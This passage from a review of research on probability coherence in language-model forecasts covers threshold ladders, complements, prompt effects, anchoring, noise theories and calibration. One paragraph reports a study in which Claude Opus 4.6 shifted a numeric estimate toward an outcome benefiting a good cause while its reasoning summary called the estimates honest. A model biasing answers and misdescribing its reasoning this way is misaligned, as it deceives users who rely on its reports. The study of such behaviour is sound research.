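They also tested ten pairs of complements and ten pairs of differently worded questions about a single event. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. Gemini, for instance, gave a probability of 0.60 to Russia controlling at least 70 percent of Donbass at the end of October 2026. In another chat, it gave 0.80 to Russia controlling at least 75 percent. The paper prints five such reversals:

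| Model | Easier rung | Harder rung | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at least 70% of Donbass | at least 75% | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia closes below $150 | below $140 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | at least 70% of Donbass | at least 75% | 0.70, 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia closes below $150 | below $140 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia closes below $140 | below $130 | 0.30, 0.60 |

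All five examples are large enough to fail the cutoff of 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues apply to their logarithmic profit. But they are only illustrations, and Filbry and colleagues count violations without measuring them, so the size of a typical reversal is unknown. The failure rates are also imprecise because there are only ten ladders per model. Six failures in ten would be compatible with a long-run failure rate of about 26 to 88 percent.

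Andrews and Sarkar used fewer thresholds but asked more kinds of questions about them. They drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided returns into four ranges, with cut points at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and used a separate session to ask about each of the 14 events those ranges can form.

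Nine of those 14 events would fit in an ordinary ladder. They are the three rungs ("at least −1", "at least 0" and "at least 1"), their three complements, and the three ranges between cut points (−1 to 0, 0 to 1, and −1 to 1). The other five join separate pieces of the scale, such as "below −1, or between 0 and 1".

Among the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean profit, 0.0021 per unit of stake, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994. On average, the largest change needed in any one answer to make the answers coherent was about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.20 for Mistral Small.

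For comparison, suppose a model answers 0.5 to all 14 questions. The probabilities of the four basic ranges must sum to one, so at least one of those answers must fall by 0.25 or more. Giving every basic range a probability of 0.25 changes none of the 14 answers by more than 0.25, so the profit is exactly 0.25. By this measure, Mistral Small's answers were almost as far from the nearest probability distribution as a constant 0.5.

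The other thirteen models fell in between. They included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each of these newer commercial models had a higher mean profit than an open-weight model from 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two models excluded zero in 101 of the 105 possible pairings, so sampling error explains few of the differences.

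The newer models' training data covered the test dates, but if anything this would have helped them. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model that had memorized the returns would score a profit of zero, because it would give a probability of one to every true event and zero to every false one. A more serious complication is that they used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some models may have reasoned more than others before answering.

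On the questions about returns two, five and ten years ahead, the mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are between three and four times the next-day figure for GPT-OSS-120B, the model used for the further experiments. The three confidence intervals overlap heavily, so there is no sign that answers become less coherent as the horizon grows from two to ten years.

### Complements, labels and trends

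Most other measurements concern relations that don't involve thresholds. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) audited Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. Jev answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. Software can act on these probabilities directly, for example by passing a case to a human when the probability exceeds a set limit. TypeSafe calls Jev a model for calibrated decisions, and researchers call this kind of system a typed-decision model.

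The audit covered 160 items. In 100 of them, Jev had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other 60 were medical research questions with passages of evidence that pointed to yes, no, or neither. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, and Li and colleagues stated this in the questions. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In a tenth question, they asked Jev to choose among all three. They sent each question as a separate request.

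They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose open-weight model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. They recorded the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word and, for some questions, also asked it to write down a probability.

| Check | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between 1 and the sum for a statement and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
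| Share of those pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Mean sum of the three label probabilities | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Nested statements out of order by more than 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% | – |

The last row is the closest to a test of neighbouring thresholds. If a sentence contradicts another, it also "contradicts it or does neither", so the narrower statement cannot be more probable than the broader one. "At least 90" and "at least 80" are related in the same way, although this row has no underlying quantity.

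Random variation accounts for little of this. When Li and colleagues repeated Jev's questions, the answers changed little. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation missed summing to one by an average of 0.064, whereas a coherent model with the same variation would have missed by about 0.013. Jev also erred in a consistent direction, with its three label probabilities summing to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's next-word probabilities usually summed to less than one, and in 196 of 480 cases it leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its negation.

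Jev's errors were concentrated in uncertain cases. The mean gap was 0.142 when its probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. On a ladder, the same pattern would put most of the errors on the middle rungs, where the outcome is most uncertain. Qwen's next-word probabilities had gaps of around 0.3 at every level of confidence. The probability for a label also differed between the yes-or-no question and the multiple-choice question, by an average of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen.

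Failures can be far larger in systems that combine several models. Kotawala used four models and gave the questions in each group to different ones. Between 33 and 94 percent of the 1,876 groups had incoherent combined answers, depending on the logical relation. In one example, four models each saw only one sector and estimated the chance that the largest IPO by an American AI startup in 2026 would come from it. The sectors covered every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 2.50. These results mostly measure disagreement among models and are weak evidence of how often one model would contradict itself.

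Older models did badly on simpler tests. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wrote 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, or the 100-metre world record. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the number itself in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. From one date to the next, the Everest forecasts should never fall and the 100-metre forecasts should never rise.

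Their score uses the rank correlation ρ between the forecasts and the years, with the sign set so that a perfect ordering gives 1:

violation = (1 − ρ) / 2.

Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. This standard is lenient because swapping two neighbouring forecasts out of five lowers ρ only to 0.9, a violation of 0.05. Even so, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42.0 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.0 percent. Before scoring, the researchers took the median of several runs, which should have removed some of the random errors.

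Fluri and colleagues used questions similar to a ladder, but they fixed the dates and asked for amounts instead of fixing the thresholds and asking for probabilities. Their results show that early chat models could violate an obvious ordering, but the percentages are not comparable with monotonicity violation rates on ladders.

### Can frontier agents "rarely fail"?

Yuan and colleagues describe incoherence as "the rule rather than the exception" when a forecaster answers each question independently. By contrast, FutureSearch, which runs a benchmark for forecasting agents (models that search for and read sources before giving a probability), writes in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that checks on complements and on events that imply one another catch only very bad forecasters, and that frontier agents "rarely fail them outright". FutureSearch does not report a failure rate.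 The tests differ enough that both statements could be true.

Tolerance is the best-supported explanation. FutureSearch expects complements to sum to one "or nearly so", while Filbry and colleagues count any deviation at all. The results for GPT-OSS-120B show how much this can matter:

| Profit that counts as a failure | Stock-days that fail, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| at least 0.001 | 48 |
| at least 0.005 | 15 |
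| at least 0.01 | 6 |

A model's failure rate depends on how large an error must be to count as a failure. Using different cutoffs on the same answers, one tester could report that a model fails about half the time and another that it rarely fails. The cutoff can also change which model looks better. In the typed-decision audit, errors above 0.1 were less common in Qwen's written probabilities than in Jev's, but Qwen's average error was almost twice as large because its failures were bigger.

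The failure rate also depends on whether ladders or pairs are counted. A six-rung ladder fails if any of its five neighbouring pairs is in the wrong order. If each pair independently had a 13 percent chance of being reversed, the ladder would fail about half the time, since 1 − 0.87⁵ is roughly 0.50. A 50 percent failure rate for ladders might therefore describe the same behaviour as a 13 percent rate for pairs. In practice the chances are not independent, because one stray answer can disturb the pairs on both sides of it, but the two rates still differ widely.

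Tolerance cannot explain everything. Gemini's reversal of 0.20 on the Donbass ladder would fail any reasonable test, and so would Mistral Small's average profit.

The violation rate also depends on the type of question. The complement rule requires two probabilities to sum to exactly 1, so with no tolerance any small error breaks it. Monotonicity only requires the probabilities to be in the right order, so widely spaced thresholds leave room for sizeable errors. In the Filbry study, Gemma gave 0.15 to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September 2026 and 0.80 to its absence, which counts as a violation because the sum is 0.95. Some pairs meant to be complements were also not exact opposites, as the Bitcoin and Tesla examples showed. For both reasons, the failures on the nested thresholds are better evidence of a real problem.

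Tests of complex relations find errors that simpler tests miss. Fluri and colleagues found strong violations by GPT-4 in 10.9 percent of complement pairs but in 58.8 percent of tests of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Jev's probabilities for three labels had a sum that differed from one by 0.141 on average, more than twice its error on a statement and its negation. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding questions about two stocks' joint returns raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline profit. An agent could therefore pass the simple checks that FutureSearch mentions and still give range probabilities that do not add up correctly.

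Newer models are not consistently more coherent. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on most checks in 2023, but Gemma 4, released in 2026, still produced reversed rungs, and GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than models released a year after it. At least five models appear both in the Andrews and Sarkar study and among FutureSearch's agents (Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol), so the difference between the two sets of results can't be due only to FutureSearch using newer models. None of these studies included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models, which were among the strongest available in December 2026, so current failure rates at the frontier are unknown.

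Research before answering is a plausible but untested explanation. FutureSearch's agents work for several minutes on each forecast and read dozens of pages. Two runs that find the same polls or historical frequencies should arrive at similar estimates, even if neither has access to the other's answer. The models in the other studies didn't have the help of such research. Filbry and colleagues gave them only the question, and ran Gemini at a low reasoning setting in the examples they print. Andrews and Sarkar supplied past returns but capped each reply at 8,192 tokens, or several thousand words.

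Research could also make a model's probabilities less coherent, because the model may find different sources in each run and give weight to different facts. When Andrews and Sarkar added a company's name and a news headline to the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became less coherent. To settle the question, a tester would have to give one model the same ladders with and without research, in separate sessions, and report the results at several tolerances.

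### Markets and people

Prediction markets provide a human baseline for questions that differ only in their deadline. For *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) collected prices from Polymarket, where traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens by a stated date. A contract's price can be read as a probability. One week before the American strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, the contract for a strike by the end of February cost $0.20, the one for the end of March $0.63, and the one for the end of December $0.75. These prices rise with the deadline, as probabilities should.

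Fan and colleagues' data covered 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. They counted each ladder once for every day on which at least two of its contracts had recent prices, which gave 12,573 ladder-days. A contract with a later deadline was priced more than 0.02 below one with an earlier deadline on only 0.6 percent of those ladder-days, or about 75.

For two contracts, a reversal of 0.02 corresponds to a guaranteed betting profit of 0.01. The probabilities from GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, allowed a profit of at least 0.01 on 6 of 100 stock-days. That is ten times the market's rate, but the model's test was harder. Its 14 questions included ranges and complements, which offer more ways to fail than a few deadlines do. Polymarket's ladders also had fewer than five contracts on average, and deadlines that are far apart are less likely to be put in the wrong order.

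Traders also have a reason to remove violations. When "yes" on a later deadline costs less than "yes" on an earlier one, a trader can make the same kind of bet as in the oil example, with real money. Buying "yes" on the later deadline and "no" on the earlier one guarantees a profit before costs, and such purchases push the two prices back into order. No comparable pressure acts on a model's answers in separate sessions.

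The traders can also see the other prices, since Polymarket often lists all the deadlines for a question on one page. This makes them closer to a model answering a whole ladder in one chat, where violations fell sharply in the Filbry study. But Fan and colleagues accepted contracts whose last trade was up to three days old, so some of the 75 or so reversals may come from comparing an old price with a new one, and a trader could not have profited from those.

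Prices in markets with little trading can still contradict each other. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes contracts on January rainfall in Dallas on Kalshi, another prediction market, whose prices implied that more than 3 inches of rain was likelier than more than 2 inches. The paper suggests thin trading or slow updating as possible reasons. Google's Gemini 3, which was forecasting the same event, identified the inconsistency and gave a probability of only 0.22 to more than 2 inches, when that contract was selling for 0.98.

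Market prices combine the judgments of many people, so orderly prices do not mean that each trader is coherent. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, individuals make systematic errors when judging probabilities. As Li and colleagues summarize it, people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite sum to about one, but their probabilities for three or more exhaustive alternatives sum to more than one. On a ladder of thresholds, such a person would be roughly coherent about whether the quantity exceeds a single threshold, but would give the separate ranges too much probability in total.

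Jev showed a similar pattern, with a small error on negations but a total of 1.14 for three labels. Qwen's next-word probabilities added up to less than one in both cases. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the complement rule almost perfectly. That result fits FutureSearch's observation about simple checks, but under support theory people should also do well on complements, so range questions would be a harder test for both GPT-5 and people.

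## Why the answers fail to fit together

After a tester rules out faulty wording and rounding, a violation can still have several causes. The model cannot see its other answers, its answers may vary at random, something else in the prompt may sway them, or it may distort all probabilities in the same way. A tester can separate these causes by changing one part of the test at a time. Andrews and Sarkar did this with GPT-OSS-120B. When each of the 14 questions had its own session, the model's answers allowed a mean profit of 0.0021.

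### Asking everything in one conversation

Violations drop sharply when a model can see its other answers. Filbry and colleagues repeated their tests in a single chat, with the earlier questions and answers visible, and went through each ladder from the easiest rung to the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma 4 31B failed only one of 30 scenarios. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, in random order, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce.

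Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply elementary probability rules, and that incoherence across conversations reflects "the absence of a persistent common representation". The first conclusion needs some care, because a model can easily pass the single-chat test by basing each answer on earlier ones. If it gave 0.76 for the 70-dollar rung, it only has to give 0.76 or less for the 80-dollar rung. For a complement, it can subtract the earlier answer from one, and for a reworded question, it can repeat the earlier answer. The first answer in the chat has no earlier answer to be consistent with, so it is no better than an answer from a separate session, and any error in it can spread to the rest of the ladder.

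The second conclusion is also uncertain. A model could have a fixed set of coherent estimates but distort each one when producing an answer. Some psychologists explain human errors this way.

Another experiment by Filbry and colleagues shows that the probabilities in one reply can add up to one and still be wrong. They gave Gemma four invented proteins, all equally likely at first, and a measurement from which it could calculate new probabilities. The correct answer was 0.967 for one protein, 0.033 for another and practically zero for the other two. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma answered 0.643 and 0.357 for the first two proteins, which is a valid distribution but far from the correct one. With reasoning on, it calculated the correct probabilities.

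Incoherence also depends on which questions the model sees together. Andrews and Sarkar found that it fell when they paired an event with its complement, but rose when they paired events where one answer gives little information about the other.

A tester could check whether a model is only fitting its answers to the visible text by altering one of its earlier answers. Suppose the model gives 0.76 for the 70-dollar threshold, and the tester changes this to 0.60 in the chat's record before asking about 80 and 90 dollars. If the later answers also drop, the model is fitting them to the text. If they stay near the values it gives in separate sessions, they depend on something more stable than the text. Neither study included such a test.

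### Random variation

Repeating the questions shows how much of the incoherence is random. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, and it gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of them. Averaging the answers before scoring them improved coherence only modestly. They conclude that randomness does not seem to be the main cause.

That may be right, but these two results don't settle it. Each stock-day has 14 questions. If the 5 percent of answers that varied were scattered at random, about half of the stock-days would contain at least one of them, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is 0.51. That is close to the 48 in 100 stock-days with a profit of at least 0.001.

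Averaging also does not remove the effect of an occasional slip. Suppose a model always gives 0.70 to an event's complement, and gives the event itself 0.30 in four sessions and 0.36 in the fifth. The profit is zero in the first four sessions and 0.03 in the fifth, an average of 0.006. Averaging the answers first gives 0.312 and 0.70, and the profit is still 0.006. Taking medians gives 0.30 and 0.70, and the profit is zero. A tester should therefore try medians as well as averages, and check whether violations remain on the stock-days where no answer changed between sessions.

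The bad set of stock-return answers described earlier may show such slips. The prompt listed 60 past returns. Written as fractions, the probabilities were 24/60 and 23/60 for two neighbouring ranges and 49/60 for the two combined. The model seems to have counted the returns in each range and divided by 60. But 24 and 23 make 47, not 49, so it probably miscounted in at least one session.

Other forecasting systems vary far more. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a forecaster built on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B retrieved documents for each question and took the median of five sampled forecasts. Its probabilities still changed by 0.06 on average between two runs that differed only in their random seed. If this variation is roughly normal, two rungs whose typical answers are 0.05 apart will come out in the wrong order about one time in four, and rungs 0.10 apart about one time in eleven.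 Random variation could explain many small reversals in a system like this one, but hardly any as large as 0.20.

### Other things in the prompt

Changing the prompt while keeping the questions the same had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar tried several additions, and these changed its incoherence by a statistically significant amount:

| Added to the prompt | Incoherence |
|---|---|
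| Share of past returns in each range | fell |
| Instructions to count past returns, start from the shares and then apply judgment | rose a lot |
| Company name | rose slightly |
| Company name and a news headline | rose a lot |
| "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" | rose |
| A gut feeling that the probability is around 70% | rose a lot |
| "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" | rose a lot |
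| Fear about the stock, a morning coffee, or savings invested in the company | rose |

Some irrelevant notes raised incoherence by an order of magnitude. It takes only a small pull on each answer to do this. Suppose a number in the prompt gets a weight w, so that the model states

(1 − w)p + 0.70w

where it would otherwise have stated p. With a weight of one twentieth, the probabilities of the four basic ranges sum to 0.95 + 4 × 0.035 = 1.09. A bettor who sells a quarter of a unit of each range keeps 0.0225, more than ten times the baseline profit. The order of the rungs would not change, however, so a test that only looked for reversals would miss the problem.

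Being influenced by the user's gut feeling is less clearly irrational than being influenced by a phone battery, which is no evidence about a stock. The researchers attached the same note to every question, including questions about an event and its complement, which can't both have a probability of 70 percent. A forecaster who treated the user's intuition as weak evidence would have different evidence in each session, so the answers wouldn't need to fit together. Something similar may explain the effect of optimism, if the model took "this" to mean whichever event the question asked about.

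The first two rows of the table fit the idea that GPT-OSS-120B was counting past returns. When the prompt gave the shares, the model didn't have to count, so it couldn't miscount. The instructions told it to count for itself and then apply judgment, and it could do both differently in each session. The headline was relevant and identical in all 14 sessions, so a coherent forecaster could have used it without contradicting itself. The headline probably gave the model one more thing to weigh differently each time, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

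Some changes to the prompt affect coherence for no obvious reason. Showing the model a second stock's past returns made its answers about the first stock less coherent. Next-day forecasts were more coherent with a prompt to think about the next three days than with a prompt to think about the next two. A coherence score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### The threshold as an anchor or a hint

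Psychologists call it anchoring when an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each question gives the model a threshold, which might pull its estimate in the same way.

Suppose a model's forecast of the oil price is a normal distribution with a mean of 80 dollars and a standard deviation of 15. When a question mentions a threshold t, the model moves the mean a fraction a of the way towards t. Its answer is then

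P(X ≥ t) = 1 − Φ((1 − a)(t − 80) / 15),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Without anchoring, the model gives 0.84 to "at least 65" and 0.16 to "at least 95". If a is 0.2, it gives 0.79 and 0.21. The ladder becomes flatter but stays in order as long as a is below one.

Anchoring on the threshold would make ranges look too probable compared with the model's threshold answers. The midpoint of the range from 65 to 95 dollars is 80, so if the model anchors on the midpoint, its mean stays at 80 and it gives the range a probability of 0.68. Its answers at 65 and 95 dollars imply only 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58.

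A sensible reader might shift their estimate in the same way. A question about oil at 150 dollars hints that somebody thinks such a price is possible. Since each session contains a different hint, the answers could be incoherent across sessions even if each one was reasonable.

Most tests of anchoring ask for a quantity instead of a probability. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the usual measure, in which the tester asks one question many times with a high number in the prompt and many times with a low one:

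anchoring index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|.

An index of zero means the anchors had no effect, and an index of one means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

For GPT-OSS-120B, the anchoring index depends on what the model knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found an index of exactly zero for factual quantities and close to one for invented ones, such as figures about made-up commodities. Bose notes that the second result could reflect rational use of the only available signal as well as bias. A future oil price lies between these cases, because the model knows a good deal about oil prices but cannot know the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors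 even when their answers are accurate, which would make forecasts more vulnerable to anchors than answers about known facts.

A tester can separate anchors from hints by changing the stated source of the number. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presented the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. When the numbers were described as random, a logarithmic version of the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, about 0.04 for GPT-OSS-120B, and about 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These questions also had known answers, so the low figures may not carry over to forecasts.

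Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models for six biases, using five short management scenarios per bias. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people, and it didn't shrink when the models reasoned for longer. Telling a model to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

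A threshold can also bias a model's estimate when a good or bad outcome depends on which side the estimate falls. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure in steps down to 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimates as honest. Betley and colleagues kept the threshold the same and switched which side benefited the good cause, so plain anchoring can't explain the bias they found. A tester should therefore keep any mention of bets, donations or investments out of a ladder.

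None of these experiments asked for probabilities at a series of thresholds. A direct test could ask the model for the price that has a 16 percent chance of being exceeded, and then for other percentages. These questions mention no price, so if they produce a narrower distribution than the threshold questions do, the thresholds have probably made the model's probabilities change too little from one threshold to the next. The tester could then repeat the threshold questions with a note that a random-number generator chose the thresholds. If the probabilities still changed too little, that would suggest the thresholds act as anchors, while a steeper change would suggest the model had been treating them as hints.

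### A regular distortion

Random mistakes can produce errors that all go in one direction. Costello and Watts (2012) use this to explain human judgment in *Surprisingly Rational*, with a theory they call probability theory plus noise. They assume that a person judges an event's probability by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. The person misreads each episode with a small probability d.

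Let P be the true share of episodes in which the event happened. The person correctly counts a fraction 1 − d of these and wrongly counts a fraction d of the others. The expected answer is

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

If d is 0.05, the average estimate is 0.86 for an event with P = 0.90 and 0.14 for one with P = 0.10, while an event with P = 0.50 still averages 0.50. Errors move estimates towards 0.50 because a very likely event occurs in most episodes, so there are many chances to miss an occurrence and few to count one that didn't happen.

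The rungs of a ladder stay in order on average, because the expected answer rises with P whenever d is below one half. Single answers can still be reversed by chance. An event and its complement sum to one on average, since

(1 − 2d)(P + 1 − P) + 2d = 1.

The ranges, however, come out too high. Take k ranges that don't overlap, and let U be the true probability that the quantity falls in any of them. The expected answers for the separate ranges sum to (1 − 2d)U + kd, because each range adds its own d. The expected answer for the whole is (1 − 2d)U + d. The difference is

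(k − 1)d.

For three ranges and d = 0.05, the difference is 0.10. On the first oil ladder, the three ranges between 60 and 90 dollars had probabilities of 0.14, 0.21 and 0.21. The noisy answers would average 0.176, 0.239 and 0.239, which sum to 0.654, but the average answer for "60 to below 90" would be 0.554.

Costello and Watts tested the theory on people with sums in which the distortion should cancel. One of them is

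P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

which is zero for any coherent set of answers. It has two added terms and two subtracted ones, so every d disappears. In two experiments, people's answers to such sums averaged close to the correct value, although their separate probabilities were biased. A tester can do the same on a ladder by adding the answers for "60 to below 80" and "70 to below 90" and subtracting those for "70 to below 80" and "60 to below 90".

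The Bayesian sampler, a rival theory, gives the same averages without any misreading. As Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, set it out, a person imagines N cases and combines the count with a prior belief centred on 0.5, whose strength is β. If θ is the person's underlying probability, the average answer is

Nθ / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β).

This is the previous formula with d = β / (N + 2β). Eighteen imagined cases and β = 1 again give d = 0.05, so we can't distinguish the two theories by averaging answers over a ladder. We might distinguish them by how much repeated answers vary. Under the Bayesian sampler, answers vary most for events with probabilities near 0.5, whereas in Costello and Watts's basic version they vary equally for all events.

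According to Tversky and Koehler's support theory, the probabilities of an event's parts add up to more than the probability of the whole because describing the parts separately draws attention to them and makes them seem more likely. Costello and Watts object that this doesn't explain why the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one, and that Tversky and Koehler had to add a separate rule for that case. But support theory, unlike the noise theory, predicts that "60 to below 90" will get a lower probability than "60 to below 70, or 70 to below 80, or 80 to below 90", even though these describe the same event.

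Wording affects the probabilities that language models give. In a test by Filbry and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.03 to at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and 0.10 to a death toll reaching "four figures". Gemma gave 0.20 to the first wording and 0.10 to the second. Both wordings list the same number of parts, so these answers show sensitivity to wording in general but are not evidence for support theory in particular.

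### Do language models show this distortion?

Early chat models looked much like people in this respect. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into eight sums that should each equal zero. As in people, the error grew as the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones by more. Larger models made smaller errors, and repeated answers varied most near the middle of the scale.

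The pattern of errors in the sums is evidence of a pull towards the middle, but it doesn't show what causes the pull. Zhu and Griffiths point out that answering 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern, with an error of 0.5 for one surplus term and 1 for two. They conjecture that training a model to predict the next word leads it to do something like Bayesian inference, but say that their results don't qualitatively distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the noise theory.

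Newer models make fewer errors of this kind. Jhang gave models descriptions of people, including a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck, and that he drove one and belonged to a birdwatching club. The second statement implies the first, just as passing a harder threshold implies passing an easier one, so it can't be more likely. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, asking the questions in separate sessions instead of together raised the combined statement's probability by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points relative to that of its less likely part. In separate sessions, Sonnet and the high-reasoning version of Flash still rated the combined statement less likely than that part on average, as they should. Jhang also cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5 broke this rule in 18.8 percent of judgments, compared with 58.5 percent for people.

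The two systems in the typed-decision audit don't fit the noise theory well. For three labels of which exactly one applies, the theory predicts that the probabilities will sum to 1 + d on average. Jev's sum of 1.14 would require d to be 0.14, which would keep its average answers between 0.14 and 0.86. But Jev gave probabilities below 0.1 and above 0.9, and those were its most consistent answers. Qwen's next-word probabilities summed to 0.71, which would require a negative d. The theory also has trouble explaining GPT-OSS-120B's identical answers in five passes, which would be unlikely if the model misread different memories each time. The formula is still useful as a benchmark because it shows what a simple pull towards 0.5 would look like.

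### Matching violations to causes

Several causes can act at once, and some have similar effects. For example, anchoring and noise both flatten a ladder and make the probabilities for its ranges too high. A nearly certain rung, such as "at least 1 dollar", helps to distinguish them. With d = 0.05, the noise theory predicts an answer of about 0.95 for that rung, whereas mild anchoring leaves the answer almost at 1.

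| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Close rungs change order from one repeat to the next | Random variation | Average many repeats and see whether the reversals disappear |
| One answer disagrees with several others, but only in some sessions | An occasional slip, such as a miscount | Use the median answer, or supply the counts |
| Violations disappear when all the questions are in one chat | The model cannot see its other answers | Plant a false earlier answer and see whether later ones follow it |
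| An event and its complement both move towards a number in the prompt | An irrelevant number, or a user's guess taken as evidence | Change the number or remove it |
| Rungs are in order but too flat, while a nearly certain rung stays near one | The threshold acts as an anchor or a hint | Ask for prices at given probabilities, or say that the thresholds are random |
| Each extra range adds about the same excess, while complements sum to one | A pull towards 0.5, from noise or a prior | Check that the excess cancels in sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms |
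| The same event gets a higher probability when the question lists its parts | Unpacking, as in support theory | Compare both wordings over many events |
| An event and its complement both get too little probability | A leaning towards "no" | Ask for a written probability instead of reading the next-word probability |

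## What violations prove about calibration when no outcomes are known

The size of a model's violations is only loosely related to its calibration error, because a violation concerns one set of answers while calibration concerns frequencies over many cases. Kato works out what a large collection of answers can prove about calibration when no outcomes are known.

Film ratings are a good test case because the same thresholds apply to every film. A tester could ask a model about thousands of unreleased films, in separate sessions, whether each will score at least 70 percent on Rotten Tomatoes and whether it will score at least 80. If the answers about 70 are calibrated, three in ten of the films given a probability of 0.3 will reach 70, and likewise for every other probability. The average answer must therefore equal the share of all films that reach 70. In the same way, if the answers about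 80 are calibrated, their average must equal the share that reach 80. That share cannot be larger than the share that reach 70, since every film that reaches 80 also reaches 70.

So calibrated answers must be coherent on average, and Kato proves this for any set of logically related questions. The argument does not require the answers about any single film to fit together.

### Calibrated answers that contradict each other

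The first section described calibrated answers to an event and its complement that never summed to one. Answers to the rungs of a ladder can also be calibrated but inconsistent. Suppose half of all films score at least 80 and the other half score below 70. Both rungs are then true for the same films. The model answers the 80 rung with 1 or 0 and is always right, but answers the 70 rung with 0.5 every time.

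| Films | At least 70 | At least 80 | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the half that score 80 or more | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the half that score below 70 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

The model's probabilities violate monotonicity by 0.5 for half the films, yet their calibration error is zero. Every film given a probability of 1 of reaching 80 does so, no film given 0 does, and half of the films given a 0.5 probability of reaching 70 reach it. The probabilities for 80 contain enough information to improve those for 70. Not using it makes the model less accurate at 70 but doesn't affect its calibration.

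The two events don't have to coincide. If a tenth of films scored in the seventies and the model always gave the 70 rung a probability of 0.6, its probabilities would still violate monotonicity for half the films, with a gap of 0.4, and the calibration error would still be zero.

The usual violation scores give the wrong result here because they count correctly ordered pairs as zero. In the table, the mean violation is 0.25. If the tester instead averages the upper answer minus the lower one, keeping the sign, the films that score below 70 contribute −0.5 and the average is zero. Kato simulated this mistake, replacing negative values with zero, for a calibrated predictor that contradicted itself on every item. In all 1,000 runs, the procedure produced a false proof of calibration error.

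### Coherent answers that are badly calibrated

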